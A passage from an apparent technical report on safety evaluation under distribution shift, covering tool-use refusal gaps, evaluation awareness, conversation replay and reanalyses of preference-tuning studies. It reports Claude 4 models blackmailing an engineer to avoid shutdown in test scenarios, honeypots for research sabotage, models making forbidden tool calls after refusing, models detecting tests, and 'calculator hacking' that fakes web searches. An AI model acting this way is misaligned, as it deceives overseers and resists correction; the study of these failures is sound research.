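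An evaluator can isolate the effect of conversation length by making the same request in the opening message and again after 20 harmless ones. A judge has to read the whole conversation to assess harm that builds up over several messages.

### From chat to tools

Adding tools is a larger shift than changing the topic or language, because a model with tools can cause harm without writing a harmful sentence. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to tool calls in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools such as a wire transfer, and chat with tools plus wording that pressures the model. A program checked each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or omitting a required approval.

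Their main measure is how often the version of a model with tools produced an unsafe call on requests that the model refused in plain chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Same, with adversarial wording | Same, with ordinary wording and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 23% |
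| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made more than twice as many unsafe tool calls after refusing. Adversarial wording had little effect on most models, so testing only attacks in chat would have missed the larger problem of unsafe tool calls. Command R looks safest more because it rarely uses tools than because it uses them selectively. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe, but it also used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. An evaluator can only see this by measuring tool use on harmless requests as well.

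The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. The versions with tools also name the tools, so both the wording and the access change, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the user's words identical and adding only the tool definitions. Running each chat request twice also helps, because it shows how often a refusal changes by chance. If a model refuses each request 80% of the time, with or without tools, it will comply on the second run with about one in five of the requests it refused on the first. None of the five models is among the strongest of 2026, so these rates don't describe today's leading assistants.

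In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models and found that each sometimes refused in its text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. A judge who reads only the final message would mark these cases as safe.

### What Anthropic held out of training

Developers face the same shift when they train for safety. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in the safety data. Nearly all the environments Anthropic used to train Claude 4 to be harmless were chats without tools. This had been enough for models used mostly in chat, but not for models that act on their own. Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but rejected this explanation because further reinforcement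 learning made the models behave better.

They measured progress on three honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to reach its goal by doing something wrong: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. They left such scenarios out of most of their training methods because they wanted a sign that good behaviour would carry over to situations nobody had thought to train on. They also ran a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Their experiments mostly used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the published scenario couldn't have been in those models' pretraining data.

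To see what happens without this separation, Kutasov and colleagues also trained on synthetic scenarios that resembled the honeypots. About 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting temptation reduced the misalignment rate on the honeypots only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these responses it fell to about 1%. But misalignment on the broader assessment did not fall. Training on scenarios close to the test made the test less informative without making the model much safer in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

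Training on a much smaller dataset of chats about users' own ethical dilemmas worked better. In these chats, users asked for advice and the assistant gave careful answers. The dataset had 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the largest honeypot set, but it produced the same improvement on the honeypots and the best overall result on the broader assessment. Chat training can therefore transfer to agents, since these chats largely closed the gap that ordinary harmlessness chats had left. Adding tool definitions to ordinary chat environments also produced a small but significant improvement, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

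The advice data contained no honeypots, but honeypots still influenced the developers' decisions because Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets by their honeypot scores. The best of many scores tends to overstate how well the selected dataset works. The broader assessment partly guards against this, but a test that nobody uses until the final model is chosen would be a stronger safeguard.

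### Evaluation awareness

Every safety test also contains a shift that the evaluator didn't choose, from the test to deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell testing from deployment, and separates this ability from any tendency to act on it. If a model does act on it, a fictional company name or an exam-style question could serve as a trigger, like the labels that Barzdukas and colleagues put in front of their questions.

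Researchers measured the rates in the table by reading models' reasoning. The Claude figures come from *EvalDetectBench*'s summary of earlier work, the GPT-5 figures from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, and the GPT-5.2 figures from Williams and colleagues. Scheming here means covertly pursuing a goal that the developer didn't intend.

| Model | Year of the measurement | What the reasoning showed | Share of samples |
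|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Awareness of a test, in scheming tests | Up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | Awareness of a test, over the course of training | Rose from 20% to 80% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Awareness of an alignment test | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Thoughts about how the task would be graded | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2026 | Awareness of an alignment test, in scheming tests | 26.8% |
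| GPT-5.2 | 2026 | The same, in real ChatGPT conversations | 0.018% |

The tests differ, so the rows don't form a trend. However, training can raise the rate within a single model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a reinforcement-learning run in which the rate rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one.

These rates are also lower bounds, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. In June 2026, Anthropic said that evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model was significant and not always verbalised. Asking the model directly avoids part of this problem. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where chance is 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's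 alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

It is less clear how much knowing that they are being tested changes what models do. OpenAI says this knowledge has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The rise in refusals that Garg and colleagues measured also suggests an effect, but a note about a safety evaluation may simply remind a model of its safety rules. Their milder comparison has the same weakness. Both of its notes said that the conversation would be logged, and adding that a safety team would check it against the usage policies raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points. Telling a model about a test also differs from letting it infer that it is being tested. Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

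Recognizing that it is being tested can also make a model look less safe. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse if it decides its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### Replaying real conversations

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies: making tests resemble deployment, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues pursue the first. They randomly sample user messages from recent, de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model and keep each conversation up to the sampled message. The new model writes the next reply, and automated graders check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model to test whether the earlier results predicted its behaviour. The study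 used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

These replays hardly look like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, which is the easiest case. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages in other models' conversations, and traces of the original model still affected how much the results looked like tests. Replays may therefore be less natural when a company switches to another developer's model.

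The evidence on forecasting is mostly good. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the challenging prompts did no better than chance. Across 60 comparisons over three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the results did not support Williams and colleagues' preregistered hypothesis that replay would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

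The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their replay software and the production system. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

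Tools make replay harder because a new model may call a tool that the old one never used, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A judge asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing and up from 11.6% without these aids.

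Replay is unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this in the estimate.

Teams without production logs can replay WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations. In OpenAI's tests, forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent production data.

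### Picking shifts for a tool-using assistant

The retailer's assistant is about to get three tools. The retailer first considers what a failure of each tool would cost, then decides it can accept losses of up to $2,400 a month per tool. All figures here are hypothetical.

| Tool | Uses per month | Cost of one failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean random tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
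| Look up an order | 30,000 | $200 (a stranger's details revealed) | 0.04% | 7,500 |
| Issue a refund | 4,000 | $80 | 0.75% | 400 |
| Change a delivery address | 600 | $400 (a stolen parcel) | 1% | 300 |

The order lookup seems the least dangerous tool, but it needs the most tests because customers use it so often. The log contains plenty of chats about orders that the evaluator can replay.

1. Compare the tuning data with the planned use, and keep the differences that could lead to a costly action. For this assistant, they are the tools themselves, the language of the second country, and long complaints.
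2. Write requests that the agents would decline, such as a refund on someone else's order. Give each to the assistant in identical words with and without the tools, in both languages, and both as an opening message and after 20 messages of a real complaint. Add legitimate requests to find out how often it refuses those.
3. Replay a random sample of recent chats with simulated tools, to estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Score the tool calls as well as the text.
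4. Keep the tests of address changes out of all safety training and prompt writing, and run them only after choosing the final model.
5. Mix test transcripts with real ones and ask the assistant which are tests. If it can tell, look for giveaways such as order number 12345.
6. Have fraud specialists attack the assistant for a fixed number of hours, and report how many attempts each success took. Don't average this with anything else.

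Suppose the evaluator tries 400 improper refund requests. The assistant agrees to 2 of them in chat but issues 16 refunds when it has the tool, a failure rate of 4%. If 10% of refund requests are improper and the assistant handles the rest correctly, wrong refunds make up 0.4% of all requests, which is below the limit of 0.75%. But the 10% share dates from when customers had to persuade a human agent. If customers learn that the assistant sometimes grants improper refunds and the share doubles, the rate rises to 0.8%, above the limit, without any change in the model. The retailer should therefore keep measuring the share of improper requests after launch.

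## Checking that the shift caused the drop

When a tuned model does worse on the target than on the source, the shift is only one possible cause. The target prompts may be harder for any model, or the reference responses may be harder to beat. For tabular data, some methods split a drop in performance into a part due to new inputs and a part due to new labels for the same inputs. Yu and colleagues note that these methods are still hard to apply to text, so evaluators of language models must rule out other explanations one at a time. Many of these checks need only scores that the evaluator already has.

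### Six methods, two base models and three shifts

In a January 2026 study, Karouzos and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with SFT alone and with five preference-tuning methods (DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO). They tested three shifts: from Reddit posts to news articles, from the AskEngineers forum to AskCulinary, and from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence and physical harm.

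For the first two shifts, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each response with a human-written one. For the third, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged unsafe responses, and the safety score is the share of responses it did not flag.

They also varied the training data. The source-only models had SFT and preference tuning on source data, while others had SFT on target data or a mixture of the two before preference tuning on source data. In another setting, called pseudo-labelling, a larger model wrote responses to target prompts, and preference tuning treated these as better than the original human responses.

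Pseudo-labelling produced the highest win rates on news, up to 83%, but it also made the summaries more alike. About 10% of them followed one template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human summaries. The gaps between the two forums were mostly small. In summarisation, source-only DPO had a gap of 31.8 points on Llama, while GRPO had a gap of 3.8.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods are highly brittle, over-specialise to the source domain, and fail to transfer without training on the target domain. They argue that offline training keeps reinforcing whatever distinguishes a fixed set of source preferences, whereas PPO and GRPO learn from the policy's own changing responses.

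### The gap before any tuning

The table gives the source-only Llama models' win rates in per cent. The last two columns are a reanalysis that subtracts the untuned model's win rates.

| Method | Reddit | News | Gap | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | – | – |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | +14.60 | +20.11 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | +44.90 | +42.13 |
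| KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | +36.09 | +35.14 |
| ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | +15.99 | +19.34 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | −0.67 | +43.73 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | +17.60 | +42.82 |

The untuned model's 29-point gap is one part of the gap after tuning:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{tuned}} = \text{gap}_{\text{untuned}} + \text{gain on source} - \text{gain on target}$$

For DPO, this is $29.01 + 44.90 - 42.13 = 31.78$. DPO training used only Reddit data but improved the win rate on news almost as much as on Reddit, so the result is hard to describe as a failure to transfer.

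DPO, GRPO and PPO gained nearly the same amount on news, so their gaps differ because of their Reddit scores. DPO's gap is 28.0 points larger than GRPO's, and 27.3 of those points come from DPO's higher Reddit win rate. PPO's gap is negative because its Reddit score fell well below the score of the SFT model it started from. Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO's result partly to forgetting the source during unstable training, rather than to learning a more general skill.

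The offline methods also differ more from one another than DPO does from the online methods. KTO gained 35 points on news and ORPO gained only 19, slightly less than SFT alone.

The gap between two domains can widen even when a model improves on both. Llama trained with SFT on news and then DPO on Reddit won 67.8% of its comparisons on Reddit and 56.8% on news, a gap of 11 points. Adding SFT on Reddit between those two stages raised the win rates to 91.9% and 65.6%, a gap of 26 points.

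OLMo fits the conclusion about offline methods even less well. Source-only DPO had a gap of −1.0 points, against 8.3 for GRPO, but it had hardly changed the untuned model's scores on either domain. After SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news, DPO on Reddit raised OLMo's win rates to 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news. The gap was 21 points, but the news score was the highest of any OLMo model trained without pseudo-labels. The same recipe also gave Llama its best news score without pseudo-labels, 68.5%, but neither model would have been chosen for having the smallest gap.

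This check fails if the tuned model's gap is no larger than the untuned model's, allowing for sampling error. In that case, the drop existed before tuning, so the evaluator shouldn't attribute it to the tuning method.

### Sampling error, the ceiling and the references

The reanalysis doesn't show that PPO is better than DPO on news. PPO leads by only 1.6 points, and with 500 test articles, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two win rates near 58% would be about 6 points. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 7,000 independent comparisons per method, or fewer if the analysis pairs the two models' results on each article. Sampling error in the untuned model's score doesn't affect this comparison, because the calculation subtracts the same score from both.

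DPO's Reddit score is also close to 100%, so it had little room to rise. Comparing odds (wins per loss) allows for this. DPO multiplied the odds by 10.9 on Reddit and by 7.3 on news, so on this scale it did help somewhat more on the source data. On news, GRPO multiplied the odds by 7.5 and PPO by 7.8, so the three methods remain close there.

To isolate the effect of preference tuning, the evaluator should use the SFT model as the baseline instead of the untuned model. DPO then gains 30.3 points on Reddit and 22.0 on news, so it added about 8 points to the gap. This supports a milder version of the original conclusion. The three methods' gains on news are again almost equal, at 22 to 24 points.

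GRPO may still be more robust in another sense. It scored only 3 points above SFT on Reddit but 23 points above it on news. To test this, one could save DPO checkpoints throughout training and find one that matches GRPO's Reddit win rate of about 63%. If that checkpoint did much worse than GRPO on news, GRPO would be transferring more at the same level of Reddit performance.

Better reference summaries for the news articles can't explain all of untuned Llama's 29-point gap, because untuned OLMo was compared against the same references and had a gap of only 2.6 points. An untuned model may also continue an article instead of summarising it, in which case part of the gain from tuning comes from learning to do the task. Reading a sample of the untuned responses would show how often this happens.

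The judge can avoid human references altogether by comparing each tuned response with the untuned model's response to the same prompt. If the tuned model wins equally often on both domains, a gap measured against human references may come from the references. This comparison is still limited because the untuned model may be weaker on one of the domains.

### When a small gap hides a failure

On the two forums, subtracting the untuned scores makes the results look worse. Karouzos and colleagues say the shift left helpfulness largely unaffected, and source-only DPO on Llama had a gap of just −0.7 points.

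| Llama model | AskEngineers | AskCulinary |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 54.59% | 61.37% |
| Source-only DPO | 60.73% | 61.45% |
| Gain | +6.14 points | +0.08 points |

DPO improved the answers to engineers' questions, but its gain on cooking questions was almost zero. The final scores are similar because the untuned model already did better on cooking, so their similarity isn't evidence that the preference transferred. The difference in gains doesn't prove that it failed to transfer either, because with 500 prompts per forum, the gain of 6 points would barely exceed its margin of error.

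The safety results raise a similar problem. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that refusing cybercrime requests doesn't carry over to violence, because source SFT raised the safety score on violence prompts to only 39–42%. But Llama's safety scores on the two kinds of prompt differed by only 4.2 points, so the tuned model still gave unsafe responses to more than half of the cybercrime prompts. It had learned little about refusing them, so there was little that could carry over to violence.

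Before interpreting any gap, an evaluator should check that tuning improved the model on the source distribution. If it didn't, the experiment can't show whether the improvement generalises.

### A judge who knows about cooking

An AskCulinary user asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey. The response from Llama with source-only DPO explained how fat runs off a bare pan, smokes and can start a fire. Karouzos and colleagues say this answers a cook's question the way an engineer would. Under their ordinary prompt, a judge only had to choose the more helpful response, so it could ignore the difference in style.

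They therefore wrote a second prompt telling the judge to act as an expert culinary critic. The criteria were accurate, useful information, a professional culinary persona, and no out-of-place engineering jargon. The table shows some of Llama's win rates on AskCulinary.

| Training | Ordinary judge | Domain-aware judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on source | 60.08% | 57.06% | −3.02 |
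| SFT on target | 64.94% | 61.45% | −3.49 |
| SFT on source, then DPO on source | 61.45% | 57.62% | −3.83 |
| SFT on both, then DPO on source | 58.80% | 60.94% | +2.14 |
| SFT and DPO with pseudo-labels | 75.52% | 79.00% | +3.48 |

The two source-only models lost 3 to 4 points, and Karouzos and colleagues infer that the near-zero gaps came partly from an insensitive judge. That is plausible, but the model fine-tuned (SFT) on real AskCulinary answers lost about as much as the one fine-tuned on AskEngineers answers. If the new prompt only penalised an engineering style, training on AskCulinary answers should have protected the model. The prompt may instead favour polished, professional prose, which many forum users don't write.

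The domain-aware judge also scored only the target, so measuring the gap fairly would require a matching judge for engineering questions, with equally strict instructions on tone and vocabulary.

The judge check fails when a second reasonable set of instructions changes the gap or the ranking by more than sampling error can explain. In this table, DPO after mixed SFT goes from 2.7 points behind source-only DPO to 3.3 points ahead. An evaluator who gets this result should report both rankings and ask people who know the domain which judge they agree with.

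The revised paper includes a human check of the ordinary judge, with 60 pairs from each forum and three volunteers per pair. Agreement between the judge and individual volunteers ranged from 62% to 80%, while the volunteers agreed with each other on 69% of engineering pairs and 77% of cooking pairs. But the volunteers weren't required to have expertise in either subject, so the check can't show whether an experienced cook would dislike the engineering style. It also left out summarisation, which had the largest gaps.

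### A better teacher or more relevant data?

Pseudo-labelling changes two things at once. The model trains on news, the target data, and it learns from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, instead of from people. If the drop then disappears, that does not by itself show that unfamiliarity with news caused it.

To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues also had the larger model write summaries of Reddit posts, then trained Llama on those.

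| Training data | SFT: Reddit | SFT: news | DPO: Reddit | DPO: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 59.57% | 36.07% | 89.87% | 58.09% |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries | 72.41% | 44.15% | 90.52% | 62.88% |
| Teacher's news summaries | 95.70% | 83.37% | 95.79% | 78.50% |

With DPO, the teacher's Reddit summaries raised the win rate on news by 4.8 points, and switching to the teacher's news summaries added another 15.6. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to the relevance of the data, reasoning that the teacher's style is the same in both conditions.

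The Reddit columns cast doubt on this. After SFT on the teacher's news summaries, Llama won 95.7% of comparisons on Reddit, against 72.4% after SFT on the teacher's Reddit summaries. Relevance to news can't explain a 23-point improvement on Reddit. Perhaps the teacher wrote fuller summaries of the longer articles, and the judge preferred these to the short summaries by Reddit users.

Only part of the improvement is specific to news. With SFT, training on the teacher's news summaries instead of its Reddit summaries raised scores by 39.2 points on news and 23.3 on Reddit, so 15.9 points are specific to news. With DPO, the news-specific improvement is $15.6 - 5.3 = 10.3$ points. These estimates are somewhat uncertain because of the ceiling on the Reddit scores. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the improvement, because SFT on a tenth of the teacher's news summaries did equally well on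 news and still won 92.8% of the time on Reddit.

The evaluation also resembled the pseudo-labelled training, which tuned the model to favour the teacher's style over that of the human references. GPT-5-nano then compared the model's summaries with human references, and in a sample of 200 pairs it chose the teacher's news summary over the human one 96.5% of the time. High scores after this training therefore partly reflect the judge's preference for the teacher's style.

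To check whether the shift caused the drop, the evaluator should have the same teacher label data from both domains, train one model on each domain, and test both models on both domains. The check fails if training on target data instead of source data improves the source score as much as the target score. In that case, the target data are better training data in general, and the improvement isn't evidence that the shift caused the original drop.

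### Reversing source and target

A model may do badly on the target because the target is hard even for models trained on it. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* therefore defines two drops. The source drop is the usual gap. The target drop compares the shifted model with one trained on the target:

$$\underbrace{S_{\text{source}\to\text{source}} - S_{\text{source}\to\text{target}}}_{\text{source drop}} = \underbrace{S_{\text{target}\to\text{target}} - S_{\text{source}\to\text{target}}}_{\text{target drop}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{source}\to\text{source}} - S_{\text{target}\to\text{target}}}_{\text{in-domain difference}}$$

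Suppose a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on another. If a model trained on the second domain scores 80 there, the shift accounts for only 5 of the 15 points. If that model scores only 70, the first model outperforms it despite the shift.

Nitay Calderon and colleagues tested over 14,000 shifts across seven language tasks, using every domain as both source and target. In five of the seven tasks, the in-domain difference explained between 75% and 96% of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drops. Many large drops therefore came mainly from moving to a harder domain. They also found cases where a model did better on an easier target than on its source, but would have done better still if trained on the target.

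Karouzos and colleagues tested each pair in only one direction, which they list as a limitation. For SFT, though, they report enough scores to reverse the summarisation pair. The table gives Llama's win rates.

| SFT on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on news |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 59.57% | 36.07% |
| News articles | 66.20% | 54.90% |

From Reddit to news, the source drop is 23.5 points and the target drop is 18.8. The in-domain difference is therefore only 4.7 points, so news is not much harder than Reddit once a model has trained on it. A newsroom could reasonably expect to benefit from collecting news summaries for training.

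In the other direction there is no drop. The model trained on news wins 11.3 points more often on Reddit than on news, and on Reddit it beats the model trained on Reddit by 6.6 points. The drop averages 6.1 points across the two directions, so most of the original 23.5-point drop comes from something other than a simple mismatch between training and test domains. For instance, the news dataset was about three times as large and may also have contained better summaries.

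A small gap can hide a loss when the target is easier, as the forum results show. SFT on AskEngineers had a gap of only 0.7 points, but it scored 4.9 points lower on cooking questions than SFT on AskCulinary. A developer who looked only at the gap would have missed the possible improvement from training on AskCulinary.

Swapping the source and target domains tests whether the mismatch between them is general. If performance drops in only one direction, the evaluator can still report that training on the source leaves a model worse on the target, but shouldn't claim that moving between the two domains is generally harmful. Running this test for DPO would require comparable human preferences for both domains, including similar amounts of data and the same pool of judges.

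### Choosing hyperparameters without looking at the target

The results also depend on settings such as the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and the point at which training stops. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) addressed this problem in image classification by introducing DomainBed, a collection of test datasets. DomainBed tries random settings for each method and compares the results under three rules for selecting a model.

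The simplest rule selects settings using held-out data from the training domains. *SAND-mask* (2021) describes this as setting aside a random 20% of each domain. Another rule leaves out one training domain at a time, trains on the rest, and picks the settings with the best average score on the omitted domains. The third rule, the oracle, selects settings using data from the test domain, which a developer facing an unknown target wouldn't have.

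In one experiment with photos from different locations, researchers first selected models using held-out data from the training locations. Invariant risk minimisation, a method designed for domain shifts, then scored $52.2 \pm 3.1$ per cent at a new location, and ordinary training scored $50.8 \pm 1.8$. When the researchers instead selected models by leaving out one training location at a time, the scores fell to $44.2 \pm 2.7$ and $47.5 \pm 0.2$, and ordinary training came out ahead. The first lead is well within its uncertainty, but a reader who saw only one table could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method was better.

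According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, DomainBed's main lesson is that carefully implemented ordinary training can match or beat many specialised methods. Some of those methods' earlier advantages may therefore have come from better tuning. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that oracle selection, which uses test data to choose a model, favours methods with more hyperparameters because they have more ways to fit that data.

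For example, suppose methods A and B both have target win rates that average 55% across possible settings, with a standard deviation of 3 points. An evaluator tries 20 settings of A and 5 of B, then keeps each method's best target score. If the scores are normally distributed, A's best will average 60.6% and B's 58.5%. A appears about 2 points better only because the evaluator tried more settings of it.

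Selecting on source data avoids this leak but doesn't always pick the most robust model. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), checkpoints with high source validation accuracy often did badly on the target. The paper suggests that misleading correlations in the source validation data are one reason. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses source validation for a fair comparison but leaves open whether it is the best way to select a model.

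For preference tuning, the evaluator should give each method the same number of trials and choose all settings on held-out source prompts. The report can also include the best scores obtained by choosing settings on target data, clearly labelled, to show what a developer with such data might achieve. If the methods rank differently under the two selection rules, the check fails, and the evaluator has to state whether the claim applies to developers with or without target data.

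Karouzos and colleagues list one set of hyperparameters per method but report no search. The two versions of the paper give different settings but the same summarisation scores.

| Setting | First version | Revised version, for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, DPO and ORPO | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Learning rate, KTO | 0.000001 | 0.0000008 |
| Strength of PPO's KL penalty | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The revised version may only correct errors in the first, but the differences matter for explaining the results. A DPO run with ten times GRPO's learning rate could move further from its starting point for that reason alone. A fair test of whether offline versus online training explains the difference in their gaps would vary the learning rate for both methods.

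Recalculating the gaps is another easy precaution. In the text of their paper's first version, Karouzos and colleagues described a serious failure of pseudo-labelled PPO, reporting that it won only 31.87% of comparisons on Reddit, but the figure in their table was 71.87%. With the table's figure, the reported gap of −29.55 points becomes +10.45, which does not indicate a failure. The revised text no longer describes one.

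### Repeating the training run

Using more test prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't measure how much the result depends on a single training run. Karouzos and colleagues fixed their random seeds, which makes a run easier to reproduce but leaves unknown what another seed would have produced. They report no repeated runs or error bars.

Results can vary much more for some methods than for others. On photos from a new location in DomainBed, the reported uncertainty ranged from 0.9 points for one method to 5.8 for another. Reinforcement learning from preferences adds randomness by sampling responses and training a reward model.

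Suppose an evaluator trains each of two methods with five seeds, and each method's win rate on the target distribution has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two average win rates is about 4.4 points, even with unlimited test prompts. A difference of 1.6 points, like the one between PPO and DPO on news, would be inconclusive.

Each repetition should cover every stage that the claim depends on. If the evaluator reuses one SFT model and one reward model for all five PPO runs, the results show only how much PPO runs vary when those two models are fixed. To support a claim about the whole procedure, the evaluator must also repeat SFT and reward-model training. If that takes too much compute, the evaluator should state which stages stayed fixed.

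A claim that one method is more robust fails this check if the difference in gaps or target scores changes sign between seeds, or if its interval includes zero. The evaluator should calculate the gap for each run and then average the gaps, since runs that do well on the source may also do well on the target. Reporting the source and target scores for every run shows whether a small average gap comes from good target performance or from occasional failures on the source.

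The order of training deserves a similar check. Llama's win rate on news was 56.4% after SFT on news and then Reddit, but 35.2% when Karouzos and colleagues reversed the stages. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of this 21-point difference the order caused.

### Looking for the target in the pretraining data

If the base model was pretrained on the target articles, the shift will usually look easier than it is. Exposure could also distort a comparison between two base models if only one was trained on the test material.

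OLMo's pretraining corpus is open, so researchers can check it for leakage. Karouzos and colleagues said in the first version of their paper that OLMo controls for possible leakage for this reason, but they don't report searching the corpus. Leakage might help explain why untuned OLMo lost only 2.6 points on news while Llama lost 29, but OLMo could also have been better at summarising long texts or following the prompt.

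An evaluator can search an open corpus for long runs of words from each test article and its reference summary. Finding both together matters more than finding the article alone, because the model could have learned what the expected answer looks like. Unless the evaluator also runs this search for the source test set, they can't tell whether exposure favours one side of the comparison.

Here is a hypothetical result for 1,000 news articles:

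| Articles | Number | Untuned win rate | Tuned, if exposure matters little | Tuned, if exposure drives the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found with their summaries | 600 | 45% | 65% | 75% |
| Not found | 400 | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 39% | 59% | 59% |

The overall win rate rises by 20 points in both cases. In the first, the model gains 20 points both on articles it had probably read and on the others. Exposure raises the absolute scores but doesn't seem to explain the gain from tuning. In the second, the model gains 30 points on articles it had probably read and only 5 on the others, so the check fails. Tuning may have made it easier for the model to draw on summaries it had already read.

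The found articles may differ from the rest in other ways. Popular stories, for instance, are more likely to appear on many websites and may also be easier to summarise. The evaluator should therefore compare articles of similar length, subject and date. Exact matching also misses paraphrases and translations, so failing to find an article doesn't prove that the model never read about the story.

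When the corpus is closed, the evaluator can use articles published after the base model's training cutoff, if the developer gives a reliable date. Both the prompts and the references have to be new. Newer articles cover newer events, so a lower score could reflect missing background knowledge rather than the loss of memorised summaries. Testing older and newer articles from the same publication, with the untuned model as a baseline for each, makes it easier to tell these explanations apart.

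## Finding out how far the result depends on the shift, and reporting it

Even after showing that a shift caused a drop, an evaluator may not know whether another reasonable shift would have reversed the finding. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, tested a DPO model and a PPO model on two public sets of harmful requests, with the same judge and the same measure. On BeaverTails, DPO gave harmful answers to 12.6% of the requests and PPO to 18.0%. On DataAdvisor, the rates were 2.6% for DPO and 0.4% for PPO. With 700 and 1,000 requests, sampling error is unlikely to explain either difference. An evaluator who used only one of these sets would have picked a safer method without seeing that the other set reverses the ranking.

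These rates are for a temperature of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, PPO's lead on DataAdvisor shrinks to 0.4 points, so the reversal also depends on the temperature.

### Six methods and five qualities

The study appeared at a student workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. It started from one SFT model based on LLaMA-7B and compared it with best-of-N, PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. The preference data combined AlpacaFarm's instructions with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each response was at least as good as a reference response in factuality, conciseness, safety and proactivity, which here means offering a helpful alternative when refusing. The study measured diversity with automatic metrics of how much repeated responses differ.

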